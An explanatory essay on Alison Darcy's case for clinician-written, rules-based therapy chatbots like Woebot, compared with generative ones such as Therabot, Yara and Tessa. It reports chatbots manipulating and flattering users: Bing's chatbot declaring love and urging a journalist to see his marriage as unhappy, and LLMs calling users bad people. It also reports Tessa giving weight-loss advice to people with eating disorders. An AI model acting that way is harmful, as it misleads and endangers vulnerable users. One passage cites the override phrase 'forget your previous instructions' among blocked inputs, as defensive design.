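# Alison Darcy's case for clinically written, rules-based therapy chatbots

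## Alison Darcy and how Woebot worked

Woebot was a chatbot that taught people techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy in which people identify distorted thoughts and unhelpful habits and practise changing them. Alison Darcy, a research psychologist, launched it in 2017, and her company, Woebot Health, closed the app on 30 June 2025. Staff writers composed every sentence Woebot sent. After the release of ChatGPT, Darcy argued publicly that chatbots built this way suited mental healthcare better than chatbots that generate their own replies.

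Darcy studied psychology at University College Dublin, then learned to code and became a software developer at a London investment bank. When the dot-com crash ended the bank's projects, she helped Bodywhys, an Irish eating disorders charity, build an online support group. Darcy recalled in Silicon Republic's *Humour is the best medicine for Woebot’s mental health chatbot* (2020) that people in rural areas had few meetings nearby, and many did not want the whole village to see them walk into one. She then earned a doctorate and did postdoctoral research at Stanford, where she treated teenagers with anorexia by video call, with their families at the kitchen table. She also led AI researcher Andrew Ng's Health Innovation Lab, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' short biography *Alison Darcy*.

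### Digital therapy that people abandoned

Darcy said in the Los Angeles Times' *Depressed but can't see a therapist?* (2017) that a person in distress could see a therapist or buy a self-help book, and there was "nothing in between". Software looked like an obvious way to fill the gap. Researchers already had good evidence that CBT delivered over the internet reduced anxiety and depression, in some trials about as well as CBT with a therapist.

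People often stopped using online self-help courses. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), the report of Woebot's first trial, cited a review that put the median rate of minimal completion at 56%. The paper tentatively attributed this to the lack of the human exchange found in a therapy session. A patient who expects a therapist to ask about last week's exercise has a reason to do it that a web page doesn't provide. People who feel depressed also tend to withdraw from most things, including self-help.

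"The key issue is engagement," Darcy said in Schweizer Monat's *People are more willing to disclose to an AI*. At Stanford, Darcy and colleagues had tried games and immersive video before they settled on a chatbot, according to the TED podcast episode *AI therapy is here. What does it mean for you?* (2024). Woebot messaged its users every day or two, asked about goals they had set and sent them a weekly chart of their moods. It was also available at night, and Darcy told TED that about 80% of conversations took place between 5pm and 8am.

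CBT suited a chatbot partly because it proceeds by structured questions and answers and deals mostly with present difficulties, so the software doesn't need to know about the user's childhood. It assumes that people's feelings depend more on their reactions to events than on the events themselves. Brodwin (2017), in *This Stanford research is pioneering a new way of treating depression*, gave a simple example: a friend forgets your birthday and you conclude that no one ever remembers you. A CBT therapist would call this all-or-nothing thinking, because it generalizes from one friend's lapse to everyone, and would help the patient notice the mistake and restate the thought more accurately. The patient does most of the work, and Darcy relied heavily on this point. In a 2024 essay for Woebot Health, she wrote that, since the technique works on the user's own thoughts, "success does not depend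 on perfect understanding" by the chatbot.

### Who wrote the replies and what read the messages

Woebot was a rules-based chatbot, which means it followed programmed rules to choose from replies that people had written in advance. The approach goes back to ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT released in 1966. ELIZA mostly turned users' statements back into questions. A generative chatbot such as ChatGPT instead runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and produces new text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. Someone can read every sentence a rules-based chatbot is able to send before any user sees it, but this isn't possible with a generative chatbot because its replies aren't written in advance.

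Woebot's dialogue was the work of writers trained in CBT and two related treatments: interpersonal psychotherapy, which works on relationships, and dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions. They interviewed people about a problem, decided what a conversation should teach and wrote the conversation around that point. Jade Daniels, Woebot's lead clinical writer, explained in *This Mental Health Chatbot Uses Humor to Get Users to Open Up* (Tepper, 2020) that users mostly answered by tapping one of about three prepared options. The writers therefore wrote much of the user's half of the conversation too, and they tested those options on real users before publishing them. According to CBS News' *Can AI help fill the therapist shortage?*, the team revised its questions and answers in weekly video sessions, and programmers then turned them into code.

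Clinicians reviewed every line. In a 2023 essay for Woebot Health, Darcy wrote that reviewers also rated programmes meant for clinical use for treatment fidelity, which is how closely the treatment delivered matches the evidence-based treatment it is meant to follow. They rated the whole body of interactions because a set of individually harmless sentences can still leave out the part of CBT that makes it effective.

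A decision tree determined the order of Woebot's lines. At each point in the tree, Woebot sent a message, and the user's answer determined which point came next. In an essay for Woebot Health, Darcy compared this design to an expert system, an older type of AI program that encodes how a specialist works through a case. Following the tree was trivial when the user tapped a button, but when the user typed freely, Woebot used classifiers, programs that assign a message to a category, to work out which branch the message belonged to.

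A company explainer, Woebot Health (2024), listed five classifiers. The first sorted descriptions of a problem into categories such as sleep, money worries, relationships or symptoms of depression. The second placed the user's mood on a spectrum, and the third interpreted what the user was doing. Tepper reported that if a user was drinking coffee, Woebot might reply that warm oil was its own equivalent. The fourth detected when someone had stopped following the prompts, so that Woebot could steer the conversation back. The fifth checked for language suggesting that the user might be in danger.

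Woebot Health trained its classifiers on messages that people had already labelled by category, then monitored the classifiers' errors using precision and recall. For a classifier that detects sleep problems, precision is the share of the messages it flags that really are about sleep, and recall is the share of all messages about sleep that it finds. A crisis classifier with high precision but low recall would rarely raise a false alarm, but it would miss many people who needed help.

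Woebot therefore used machine learning only to interpret users' messages, so journalists could correctly call the app "AI-powered" while Darcy correctly called it rules-based. *AI at Woebot Health* (Gallagher and Srinivasan, 2023) sets out the company's policy after LLMs arrived. An LLM could help interpret a message and route the user to human-written text. Woebot used LLM-written replies only in supervised research studies, not in any commercial or public version.

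### One conversation from start to finish

Woebot opens by asking what is going on in the user's world and how they feel. The user answers by tapping a word or an emoji, so someone anxious about work might tap "anxious". Woebot follows a cheerful answer with a short lesson about CBT, with jokes, and an unhappy one with an offer of help. In the session used for *Woebot, the virtual therapist*, an episode of the podcast *Should This Exist?*, it asked whether the user wanted help or had just wanted to let it know, and added, "Both are okay."

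The user accepts, and Woebot asks them to describe the problem in their own words. In the example Woebot Health published, the user types, "I'm worried my coworkers don't like me." The problem classifier returns two categories for this sentence. Woebot then sends the line prepared for that result, "Sounds like you're dealing with stress or anxiety and a relationship problem", and asks whether that is right.

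Darcy told TED that that question was a suitable reply even when the classifier had low confidence in its result, because a good listener checks anyway. The classifier was wrong often enough to need the check. In a 2023 company trial, the rules-based Woebot characterised users' problems accurately 69% of the time, according to the users' own answers (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*).

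Once the user confirms, Woebot moves to an exercise. The version that Campellone and colleagues tested had one called the Thought Challenger, which has three stages. First, the user puts the negative thought into words. In the podcast session, Woebot's prompt was to imagine what the thoughts would say if they had a voice. Our anxious user might type, "Nobody at work can stand me."

Next the user looks for the distortion. Woebot explains that cognitive distortions are errors in thinking that feel true, and asks about particular ones. When the journalist Elizabeth Svoboda tried the app for *When Your Psychologist is an AI*, Woebot asked whether a thought about failing on a project involved catastrophising, and then whether it involved black-or-white thinking. In our user's thought, the word "nobody" shows all-or-nothing thinking, the same leap as with the forgotten birthday.

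Finally the user rewrites the thought, perhaps as "Two people were short with me today, and the others were the same as usual." Woebot cannot check whether this is true, since its only information about the coworkers is what the user typed. The user supplied the evidence and drew the conclusion. The whole conversation takes about five to ten minutes.

Woebot followed different branches of its script for different problems. In an exchange that Brown (2021) published in the *New York Times*, Woebot checked that the user had a relationship problem and then offered to teach relationship skills. It added that the bad news was that the user would have to "accept 100% of the responsibility for changing the relationship". When the user asked why, Woebot replied that people can only control their own part. Many therapists would say something similar, but they would normally learn about the relationship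 first, whereas Woebot's writers had to choose the wording without knowing whose relationship it would be about.

The journalist Svoboda ran into the same limit when she typed about a fear that colleagues were judging her. Woebot asked whether some of the anxiety might be worth keeping, and joked about its own healthy worry about rain, which could land it in a bag of rice. Svoboda, who had a history of severe anxiety, found this flippant. Clinicians had approved the line, which may have been fine for a mildly worried user but was wrong for Svoboda.

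### What Woebot was not meant to be

Woebot Health openly presented Woebot as a robot. It had a robot's name and icon, and in its stories it was friends with a coffee maker called Kylie. Fitzpatrick and colleagues reported that users in the 2017 trial learned at the start that the bot might seem like a person but was closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book". Darcy thought this helped because she believed people disclose more when no one is there to judge them.

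Woebot was not meant to be a therapist either, though this distinction was harder to maintain. Darcy told TED that it was "explicitly not therapy", but on *Should This Exist?* she had earlier called it "DIY therapy". In 2017 she told the *Los Angeles Times* that she had no interest in people seeing Woebot as a clinical health tool, but the company later developed programmes for specific conditions, including an eight-week course for new mothers. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) tested that course as an investigational product, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not cleared or approved. The paper still describes Woebot as a "self-help ally that is explicitly not a human or a therapist".

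The company's explainer stated that Woebot was not a suicide prevention service and that no one at the company reviewed worrying messages in real time. According to Tepper, the app matched typed text against set patterns in 2020. If a message resembled "I'm thinking of hurting myself", Woebot asked whether the user was in a crisis and, if so, gave a helpline number. Later versions used a trained classifier and offered a list of helplines. For the version Campellone and colleagues tested, the people labelling the classifier's training messages looked for "clear intent" to do harm or mention of a recent act.

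Jon LaPook, CBS News's chief medical correspondent, tested the detection by posing as a depressed parent. When he typed that he could do nothing about it now and would "jump that bridge" when he came to it, Woebot offered helplines. When he typed only the words about the bridge, it did not. Neither message states a clear intent to do harm, so if the app was using the same standard, the first result was arguably a false alarm, though a welcome one. Two tries by one reporter show that a few words of context could change the outcome, but they can't establish an error rate.

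### The 2021 study of users' bond with Woebot

A common objection was that therapy depends on a relationship and people would not form one with software. Psychologists call this relationship the working alliance. It consists of the bond and shared purpose between a person and a therapist, and psychologists measure it by questionnaire. In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) set out to measure Woebot users' alliance with the chatbot.

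The researchers used a standard questionnaire of twelve statements, replacing the word "therapist" with "Woebot". Four statements concern the bond, such as "I believe Woebot likes me", and the other eight cover agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. Woebot presented the statements to users in the chat within three to five days of registration. The study was retrospective and used existing data from adults who had signed up during two periods between November 2019 and August 2020. The researchers assigned no one to a comparison treatment.

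The average bond score was 3.84 out of 5. Darcy and colleagues compared this with scores from earlier publications, which were 4.0 for individual CBT with a therapist and 3.8 for group CBT. Users with more depressive symptoms reported almost the same bond as everyone else. At first glance the result is striking, particularly because the therapists' patients had answered after two to eight weeks of treatment and Woebot's users after less than one week.

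The sample is the main reason for caution. About 20% of eligible users (36,070 of 177,212) completed the questionnaires in time. Anyone who disliked Woebot and deleted it on the first day had no chance to answer, and those who found it tiresome had little reason to. The comparison is also loose. The authors ran no statistical test between the groups, and the group CBT figure comes from a trial with patients in treatment for tinnitus, or ringing in the ears.

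The other scores were less favorable. Users gave the tasks an average of 2.99, and the lowest-rated statement, at 2.53, was that the sessions had made them clearer about how they might change. The highest-rated, at 4.20, was "Woebot and I respect each other." It is hard to know what users meant by agreeing with this about a program that keeps reminding them it is a robot. They may have felt something like a patient's trust in a therapist, or they may just have thought the app was polite.

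All five authors worked at Woebot Health, which they listed among the study's limitations, along with the lack of a direct comparison group. They also declined to share the data, calling them proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how the 20% who answered differed from the rest. Darcy disclosed stock options in Woebot Health in her 2024 slides, *National Academies AI and Neuroscience Workshop*, where she presented the bond study under the heading that some chatbots create a "human-level bond".

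## Darcy's argument and the case for generative chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the press was soon discussing its use for emotional support. Darcy responded in a 2023 essay for Woebot Health. She welcomed LLMs as a new chapter in how people use computers and acknowledged that the largest developers had made no health claims for them. But she called them "not yet ready for use in mental healthcare" and argued that, for now, mainly rules-based chatbots suited healthcare better.

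### The argument of the 2023 essay

Darcy began by arguing that because researchers tested CBT as a particular set of steps, their results provide little evidence that a conversation that skips some of those steps will help a patient. Clinicians could compare all of Woebot's text with the tested treatment before release. An LLM bases its replies on patterns in text taken largely from the internet. A reply may be good CBT, but nobody has checked it before the user reads it.

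Darcy thought human therapists had a fidelity problem too. She told Schweizer Monat that clinicians rarely practise what research has found effective, and that psychology was probably the only branch of medicine where practitioners get worse with experience. If that's right, a script that never varies has an advantage over a therapist who drifts from the method.

LLMs also hallucinate, presenting false or invented content as fact. Their confident tone makes this worse in healthcare, because someone who is unwell and looking for guidance is badly placed to check what they say. The essay gave no figures. Hepburn, in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, cites a December 2023 benchmark in which ChatGPT made up unverifiable information in about 19.5% of its responses. That figure is a poor guide to today's therapy chatbots because the test was general and OpenAI has long since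 replaced the model.

Darcy's essay describes how, in early 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine declared its love for a *New York Times* journalist and tried to convince him that he was unhappily married. Other LLMs had told users that they were bad people. Darcy thought such a remark could do as much damage as bad advice, because it confirms what many people already fear about themselves and carries more weight coming from software that seems knowledgeable. A declaration of love crosses an obvious boundary for a therapist and distracts the person from the work they came to do. Darcy acknowledged that none of this had happened in a healthcare setting, but she argued that the developers hadn't foreseen it even in highly public launches, so they were a long way from being able to rule it out for patients.

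Darcy next argued that the objective function of a mental health chatbot, the outcome that developers train or tune it to maximise, has to be clinical improvement. Social media companies had optimised for attention, and their products came to favour divisive, emotionally charged content. A chatbot that tried to keep people talking as long as possible might also do harm, and the harm might be hard to spot at first. Therapy is hard work for the patient, and developers who design a product to hold someone's attention have a reason to leave the hard parts out.

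Finally, Darcy wanted independent regulation of any software that claims to treat mental illness. App stores were already full of products marketed as evidence-based, most of them with no evidence, and users had no realistic way to tell which claims were true. Darcy feared that the bad apps would discredit the good ones. She wanted independent experts to weigh the benefits against the harms, but she didn't ask regulators to eliminate risk, since no treatment works for everyone. Woebot Health had a commercial interest in regulation. It had already hired compliance staff from the FDA and paid for trials, so strict rules would have burdened its competitors more. That interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

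### Which reasons favour written replies

The arguments about the objective function and regulation would be just as good if Woebot had run on an LLM. A scripted app can also be designed to hold people's attention. Its writers can end every conversation on a cliffhanger, and its programmers can add streaks and reminders. Woebot messaged people every day or two, and Darcy told TED's podcast in 2024 that the team had wanted to make good thinking habits so engaging that people would want to interact every day. Bringing someone back to a five-minute exercise is different from keeping them in an app all evening, but a daily reminder can be used for either purpose.

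Developers can also design a generative chatbot not to prolong conversations. Gallagher and Srinivasan wrote that Woebot Health's guardrails for LLMs included a maximum number of turns, checks for off-topic messages, and checks on the model's output.

"Objective function" is a loose description of how Woebot worked, because its writers revised its sentences themselves and no algorithm adjusted them to maximise recovery. When TED's host asked how the company measured success, Darcy answered that the ground truth was "do you feel better now or not?" This is much easier to measure than recovery, but it is sometimes misleading. A standard CBT treatment for anxiety is to face the feared situation in small steps, and most people feel worse when they start. Developers of either kind of chatbot have to decide whether to prioritise how the user feels tonight or in two months.

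I expect a bad choice to do more damage in a generative chatbot, though. If developers tune an LLM on users' approval, it can learn to flatter users in any sentence, while a script contains flattery only where a writer chose to put it.

Treatment fidelity favours written replies, but by less than it first appears. Even when clinicians have approved every line of an exercise, the software can still give it to the wrong person. Woebot sometimes misread what users typed and relied on them to correct it. Supervisors could also check an LLM's conversations the way they commonly judge human therapists, by scoring a sample of recorded sessions. They would learn how often the model strays from the treatment, but they couldn't stop it from straying in the next conversation.

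Darcy's case is clearest for hallucination, insults and flirtation. Scripted lines can be wrong too, and Darcy complained in her essay that many apps had given out inaccurate and even harmful information before LLMs. But a mistake in a script stays there, so once somebody notices it, the company can delete it for everyone. An LLM can make a mistake once, in a private conversation, and nobody else may ever see it.

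I find another of Darcy's reasons more interesting because it is specific to therapy. TED's host read out a remark from a recent article in which Darcy described an LLM "butting in" to tell people how they should be thinking. Developers train general-purpose assistants to answer questions, which is what users want in most settings. In CBT, the user is supposed to find the distortion in their own thought, so a chatbot that points it out has done the exercise for them, even if everything it says is true and kind. Unlike hallucination, this is a matter of conversational style, and better training might well fix it.

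### Woebot's own incentives

Schweizer Monat's interviewer objected that Darcy, too, had an economic incentive for people to use her chatbot. Darcy replied that people who make medical devices generally hope to earn money from them, and that what matters is how they earn it. Woebot Health had stopped offering the app directly to consumers after 1.5 million people had used it for free. Healthcare providers now paid for it and gave it to patients when a clinician thought it appropriate. Darcy said there was no need to continue the conversation once a user felt better.

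This is a reasonable answer, and it removes the most direct temptation, to sell advertising or subscriptions to people who can't put the app down. Some temptation remains, because a hospital deciding whether to renew a contract will probably ask how many patients use the product, and usage figures are available long before evidence of recovery. Darcy sounded unsure about the money, telling the interviewer, "We have to hope that this is a business model that works out."

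Darcy also pointed to how briefly people used Woebot. According to Good Good Good's *Woebot makes the case for AI therapy in new TED Talk*, she said the average encounter lasted five to six minutes, with the longest conversations between 2am and 5am. Sessions could be short because the app isn't trying to hold people's attention or because people find it a bit dull, so the figure can't settle the matter without some evidence of whether users got better.

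### How Darcy's view developed

Darcy never claimed that LLMs would stay unsuitable. In July 2023 she announced in a post for Woebot Health that the company had registered a trial comparing some of Woebot's features with versions that used an LLM. She wrote that LLMs still had problems generating text, and that the company had got the best results by using them to understand users while people wrote the replies. This is consistent with the essay from earlier that year. An LLM that only chooses between human-written replies can still misread a user, but it can't invent a medical fact or tell a user it loves them.

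The trial had finished by 2024. Users were about equally satisfied with both versions, even though the LLM was much better at identifying their problem. In her essay for Woebot Health that year, Darcy suggested that the company might have given the LLM too little to do, or that people might not yet be able to tell the two kinds of chatbot apart. She also thought that Woebot made up for its wrong guesses by checking them with users.

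Darcy expected LLMs to help with engaging patients and with choosing the right CBT technique for the right person at the right time. She doubted that a cleverer chatbot would improve the techniques themselves, because clinicians had refined them over several decades and they work only if the patient engages with them. Woebot Health had just begun enrolling people in another study to test whether LLMs could help in the ways she expected.

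This is a larger concession than it seems. Darcy had called engagement "the key issue" and had built a chatbot because people abandoned online courses. If LLMs improve engagement, they ease the problem she thought had held digital therapy back. Better understanding probably wouldn't explain all of that improvement, because users see only the replies, and Darcy had just reported that they didn't seem to notice when the chatbot understood them better. Some of the gain would presumably have to come from the replies themselves, which she wanted people to keep writing.

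On TED's podcast in June 2024, Darcy said she was "sort of agnostic" about how to achieve human wellbeing, "within reason", and would use better tools when they arrived. By then she thought the biggest risk was that other companies would underestimate how difficult this work was, one of them would fail publicly, and the public would lose confidence in the technology and give up on it altogether.

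The following April, Darcy discussed Woebot with the author Kelly Corrigan on stage in Vancouver, in a conversation that TED titled *The mental health AI chatbot made for real life*. Corrigan wondered whether people might come to prefer a perfectly responsive chatbot to "dumb, boring, incomplete, half-asleep humans". Good Good Good reports that Darcy compared Woebot to a tennis ball machine, which lets players practise their swing so that they play better with another person. The comparison suits a scripted chatbot fairly well, since a ball machine doesn't understand tennis but is useful because it sends the same ball as many times as the player needs.

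It also shows a limit of scripts. Someone dreading a conversation with their boss might want to rehearse it, and the chatbot would then have to play the boss and respond to whatever the user said, which writers can't prepare for. TwinMind's *The Mental Health AI Chatbot Made for Real Life*, a software-generated summary of the talk, lists role-play as a use of generative AI that Darcy was exploring. A machine summary is weak evidence of what anyone said, but the idea fits her remarks from the year before. When Corrigan asked whether AIs or humans had more potential for damage, Darcy said that both had plenty.

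Woebot closed less than three months later. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reported that Darcy blamed the closure on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and that she and a team of nine were working on something new that would avoid the agency. That is awkward for someone who had argued that nobody could judge a health tool without regulation, although a product that makes no medical claims may not need the FDA's authorisation. Darcy doesn't appear to have said publicly since July 2025 whether she still prefers written replies.

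### Jacobson's case for generation

Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth, leads the development of Therabot, a generative chatbot that reduced symptoms more than a waiting list did in its first trial. Jacobson, who had previously worked on rules-based chatbots, told Hepburn that with most digital treatments "Everybody gets the same content", and that it doesn't feel as though the content reflects the person very well. People then stop using the software, often within days.

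Hepburn supports this with a figure from a 2022 paper, which cited research that only 4% of people who download a mental health app are still using it 15 days later. But the figure covers all kinds of mental health apps, and people stop using apps for many reasons, so it can't show that fixed wording makes people leave or that generated wording would keep them longer.

Jacobson's point about overlapping problems is stronger. Many people have more than one condition, and the conditions affect each other. His example is someone who drinks at parties to dull their social anxiety. A rules-based chatbot has to deal with the drinking and the anxiety one at a time, but the person needs to understand how one leads to the other. In principle, writers could prepare a conversation for anxious drinkers, but they would then need another for anxious drinkers who can't sleep and another for those whose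 marriages are in trouble. There would soon be more combinations than any team could write for.

Speaking to Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, Jacobson compared rules-based chatbots to a cable company's phone menu. He granted that such a system won't say anything its developers didn't intend. But developers have to anticipate every route a conversation might take, and users get frustrated when the one they want isn't available.

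Jacobson doesn't think just any LLM is suitable. He said the most common approach is to instruct a general model to act as a therapist, which he considers probably the least effective way to get evidence-based replies. A developer can also supply documents for the model to consult as it answers. Therabot's team instead used fine-tuning, which meant further training an existing model on chosen examples from experts to change its internal settings. By Jacobson's count, more than 100 people had spent 100,000 hours on the project over six years.

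So Therabot, like Woebot, needed a great deal of human writing and clinical judgement. But Woebot's users read the experts' own sentences, while Therabot's users read new ones from a model that has learned to imitate experts. Therabot's developers trained it to behave like people who know how to bring about clinical improvement, rather than optimising it for improvement directly, and then ran a trial to see whether it helped users improve.

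This kind of training can address some of Darcy's concerns from 2023. If a user tells Therabot "I love you", the model should ask what makes them feel that way, as a therapist would, rather than return the affection. Jacobson still wanted users to feel attached to Therabot, because he thinks people benefit from therapy only if they have some trust in the therapist. Darcy had measured the same kind of bond in Woebot's users and was proud of it, so the two disagree less about relationships with software than one might expect.

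They disagree more about when humans should check the text. Woebot's clinicians read each line before any user did. During Therabot's trial, the research team monitored every message in close to real time, but participants had already read any inappropriate message, such as medical advice, by the time the team contacted them to correct it. Close monitoring also gets expensive as the number of users grows, and Jacobson said future trials would rely more on algorithms that classify risk.

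Jacobson's team also decided that Therabot should keep talking to someone in a crisis. The app displays a flashing button for emergency services and alerts the staff, who call or text the person, while the chatbot continues to generate its own replies. Jacobson reasons that some people will refuse every other kind of help, and he would rather not take away the one kind they will accept.

### Why Braidwood closed Yara

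Joe Braidwood came to nearly the opposite conclusion about people in crisis. He and the clinical psychologist Richard Stott founded Yara, a generative therapy app, and closed it in November 2025. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) quotes his LinkedIn announcement, in which he said that AI could be wonderful for everyday stress or poor sleep, but that when someone truly vulnerable reaches out it becomes "Not just inadequate. Dangerous." Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) reports him as saying that even chatbots trained on mental health content add to the risk for people with the most serious difficulties.

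Offering the app only to people with mild problems would be difficult. Braidwood told Lazzaro that Yara had found no clear line between wellness and clinical care. Some people don't know how unwell they are, and anyone's condition can get worse after they sign up. He also said that the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, is "just not very good at longitudinal observation", so it can miss small signs that build up over weeks. Yara's last attempt at a solution was to give the app two modes, one that offered emotional support and one that tried to get the person to outside help as quickly as possible.

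Braidwood's testimony deserves some weight, since founders don't often call their own product category dangerous. But his fears came from events elsewhere, not from Yara's users. The app had only a few thousand of them, and he said that nothing alarming had ever happened. Those events included the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose parents blame ChatGPT. OpenAI's statement that more than a million people a week express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT prompted his final decision. Yara had also run out of money in July, and a new Illinois law restricting AI therapy had made it harder to raise more.

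Yara was probably also a weaker test of generative therapy than Therabot. According to Lazzaro, it ran on models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, with strict instructions, filters on users' messages and other AI software supervising the conversation. This sounds closer to the prompting that Jacobson criticised than to his team's fine-tuning. A critic of Braidwood could fairly say that he showed the limits of what a startup with less than $1 million could build.

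His objection would also apply, at least in part, to Woebot. Woebot Health told users that the app wasn't a crisis service, but people in crisis could still open it, and it had to recognise them from what they typed. If it didn't, it would continue with an approved exercise about distorted thinking, which might be useless or even insulting to someone in danger. A generative chatbot that missed the crisis could go on to discuss the person's plans with them.

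## Whether written replies make a therapy chatbot safer

Clinicians can check every line of a chatbot's script, but they can't check every conversation those lines can produce.

In a short script, a chatbot might speak six times and pick one of four written replies each time. If the four options at each turn don't depend on earlier replies, clinicians have 6 × 4 = 24 lines to review, which would take them a morning. But users could see 4⁶ = 4,096 different sequences of those lines, and reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 340 hours. Two extra turns would add only eight lines but raise the number of sequences to 65,536.

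Writers could give each path its own follow-ups, but the same six turns would then need 5,460 lines. So in practice a line has to make sense after many different conversations, including some its writer didn't anticipate. The count also leaves out what users type themselves, which can vary without limit.

### Approved lines at the wrong moment

Lilly Payne, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), used Woebot during the pandemic and later described it to the public broadcaster KQED. Payne did not want to die, but her OCD made her afraid that she might one day think about taking her life. When she typed the word "suicide", Woebot "immediately flagged me as being in crisis" and offered crisis resources. There was nothing wrong with the message itself, but it seemed to confirm her existing fear that she was in danger. She thought the alert could have made things worse if she hadn't already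 been through therapy.

Darcy replied by email that Woebot was "not intended for people with OCD" and, most importantly, was "not appropriately used as a crisis service". Both points are fair, but they rely on users to know their diagnosis and stay away. A better classifier would help, though if Woebot Health had made the existing one sensitive enough to catch the CBS reporter's bare remark about jumping off a bridge, it would probably also have flagged more people like Payne.

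Tessa, a chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder, provides a much fuller record of such errors. Its designers, who included Nicholas Jacobson, read its conversations with 2,409 users and reported what they found in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022). Tessa was rules-based at the time. Its writers had included plenty of general praise to keep people going, and Tessa sometimes gave it in response to disturbing messages. One user said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa called it "awesome" that she could recognise such a moment. Another, asked for a small healthy eating goal, typed "Don't eat." Tessa told her to "pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work".

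The team changed the second reply to thank users for thinking about the question. The new reply no longer praises someone for not eating, but it still doesn't comment on the answer.

Tessa also raised false alarms. A user wrote that she was "only hurting myself" by talking badly about her body, and the chatbot asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no. The conversation looped for ten more lines until she typed "I broke the bot" and left for good.

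Chan and colleagues spent at most 60 hours reading transcripts over six months. After many corrections, they found only a few minor errors in the next 26,305 user comments, which shows how little time a team needs to repair a script. But the reviewers read the transcripts about once a month, so a user could see a bad line weeks before they did. They also warned that errors increase exponentially as conversations get longer and more complex, as the number of sequences does in the six-turn example.

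### How Tessa came to give weight-loss advice

In spring 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) announced that it was closing its helpline after more than 20 years, and promoted Tessa as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried it. Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, aiming for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000. According to CBS News, it also suggested measuring her body composition with a skinfold caliper. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

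By then Tessa was no longer purely rules-based. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, which operated Tessa, said that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to create new responses.

Accounts differ on who knew about the change. Rauws said it was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. Both could be telling the truth, since a contract can allow upgrades without anyone at the charity realising that its chatbot can now write its own answers. Rauws also said NEDA had reported another unsuitable generated answer earlier in 2023, but Thompson didn't know which incident he meant. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead Tessa's design, told CBS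 her "best estimation" was that someone had added generative features.

An earlier complaint came in October 2022 from Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders organisation. She showed NEDA that Tessa was telling users to choose healthy snacks over "unhealthy" ones such as chips. Rauws said this came from the scripted text, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Ostroff told Michigan Public that "it doesn't matter if it's rule-based [AI] or generative", because that kind of language harms people with eating disorders either way.

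*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, a 2023 paper, argued that Tessa had never truly been rule-based, because an AI algorithm helped determine its replies. But that algorithm judged whether a user's comment was positive or negative and then selected a written response, much as Woebot's classifiers did. Because it chose among written responses, it could misplace praise but not make up a calorie target.

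The weight-loss advice therefore supports Darcy's argument, but it also shows that written replies protect users only as long as the company running the software sticks to them, a point she had less reason to stress. The public was using a different version of Tessa from the one Fitzsimmons-Craft's team had tested.

### The trial of Woebot with and without an LLM

Woebot Health tested the two kinds of chatbot against each other in October 2023. Campellone and colleagues had 160 US adults use Woebot for two weeks, randomly assigning 81 to a version that contained an LLM and 79 to a rules-based one. Participants didn't know which version they had. Both versions offered the same few features, mainly a conversation about the user's mood, the Thought Challenger and a gratitude journal.

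Users of the generative version never dealt with the LLM directly. The software put what they typed, and what the LLM wrote back, through a series of guardrails:

1. A classifier looked for language suggesting danger. If it found any, the software offered the user helplines and did not send the message to the LLM.
2. A second classifier looked for off-topic messages, including gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions", and the software steered those users back to the conversation.
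3. The software sent the remaining messages to the LLM with a set of rules. The LLM was not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's words. If it couldn't answer, it was to apologise and ask again.
4. Microsoft's Azure service, which hosted the LLM, filtered both the prompt and the reply for harmful content, such as hate or self-harm.
5. Woebot's software checked the format of the reply and searched it for banned words before showing it to the user.

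So even the generative Woebot used a prepared response when a user seemed to be in danger. This was a sensible precaution, but it means we can learn almost nothing from the trial about how well an LLM responds to someone in crisis.

| Measure | With LLM | Rules-based |
|---|---|---|
| Problems correctly reflected, according to users | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Satisfaction at the end (out of 32) | 23.5 | 24 |
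| Bond with Woebot at the end (out of 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Average number of conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |
| Correctly guessed which version they had | 66% | 34% |

The first row shows the main weakness of the script. But users could correct Woebot's wrong guesses, and they were about as satisfied as those with the generative version. The last row suggests that users couldn't tell the versions apart, since about two-thirds of each group believed they had the generative one. The trial was too small to show whether any of these differences would appear in a larger group, and Campellone and colleagues did no statistical tests.

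There were no serious adverse events, and the researchers attributed no adverse events of any kind to the app. After the trial, two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 replies the LLM had generated. They looked for advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions, and recorded no failures.

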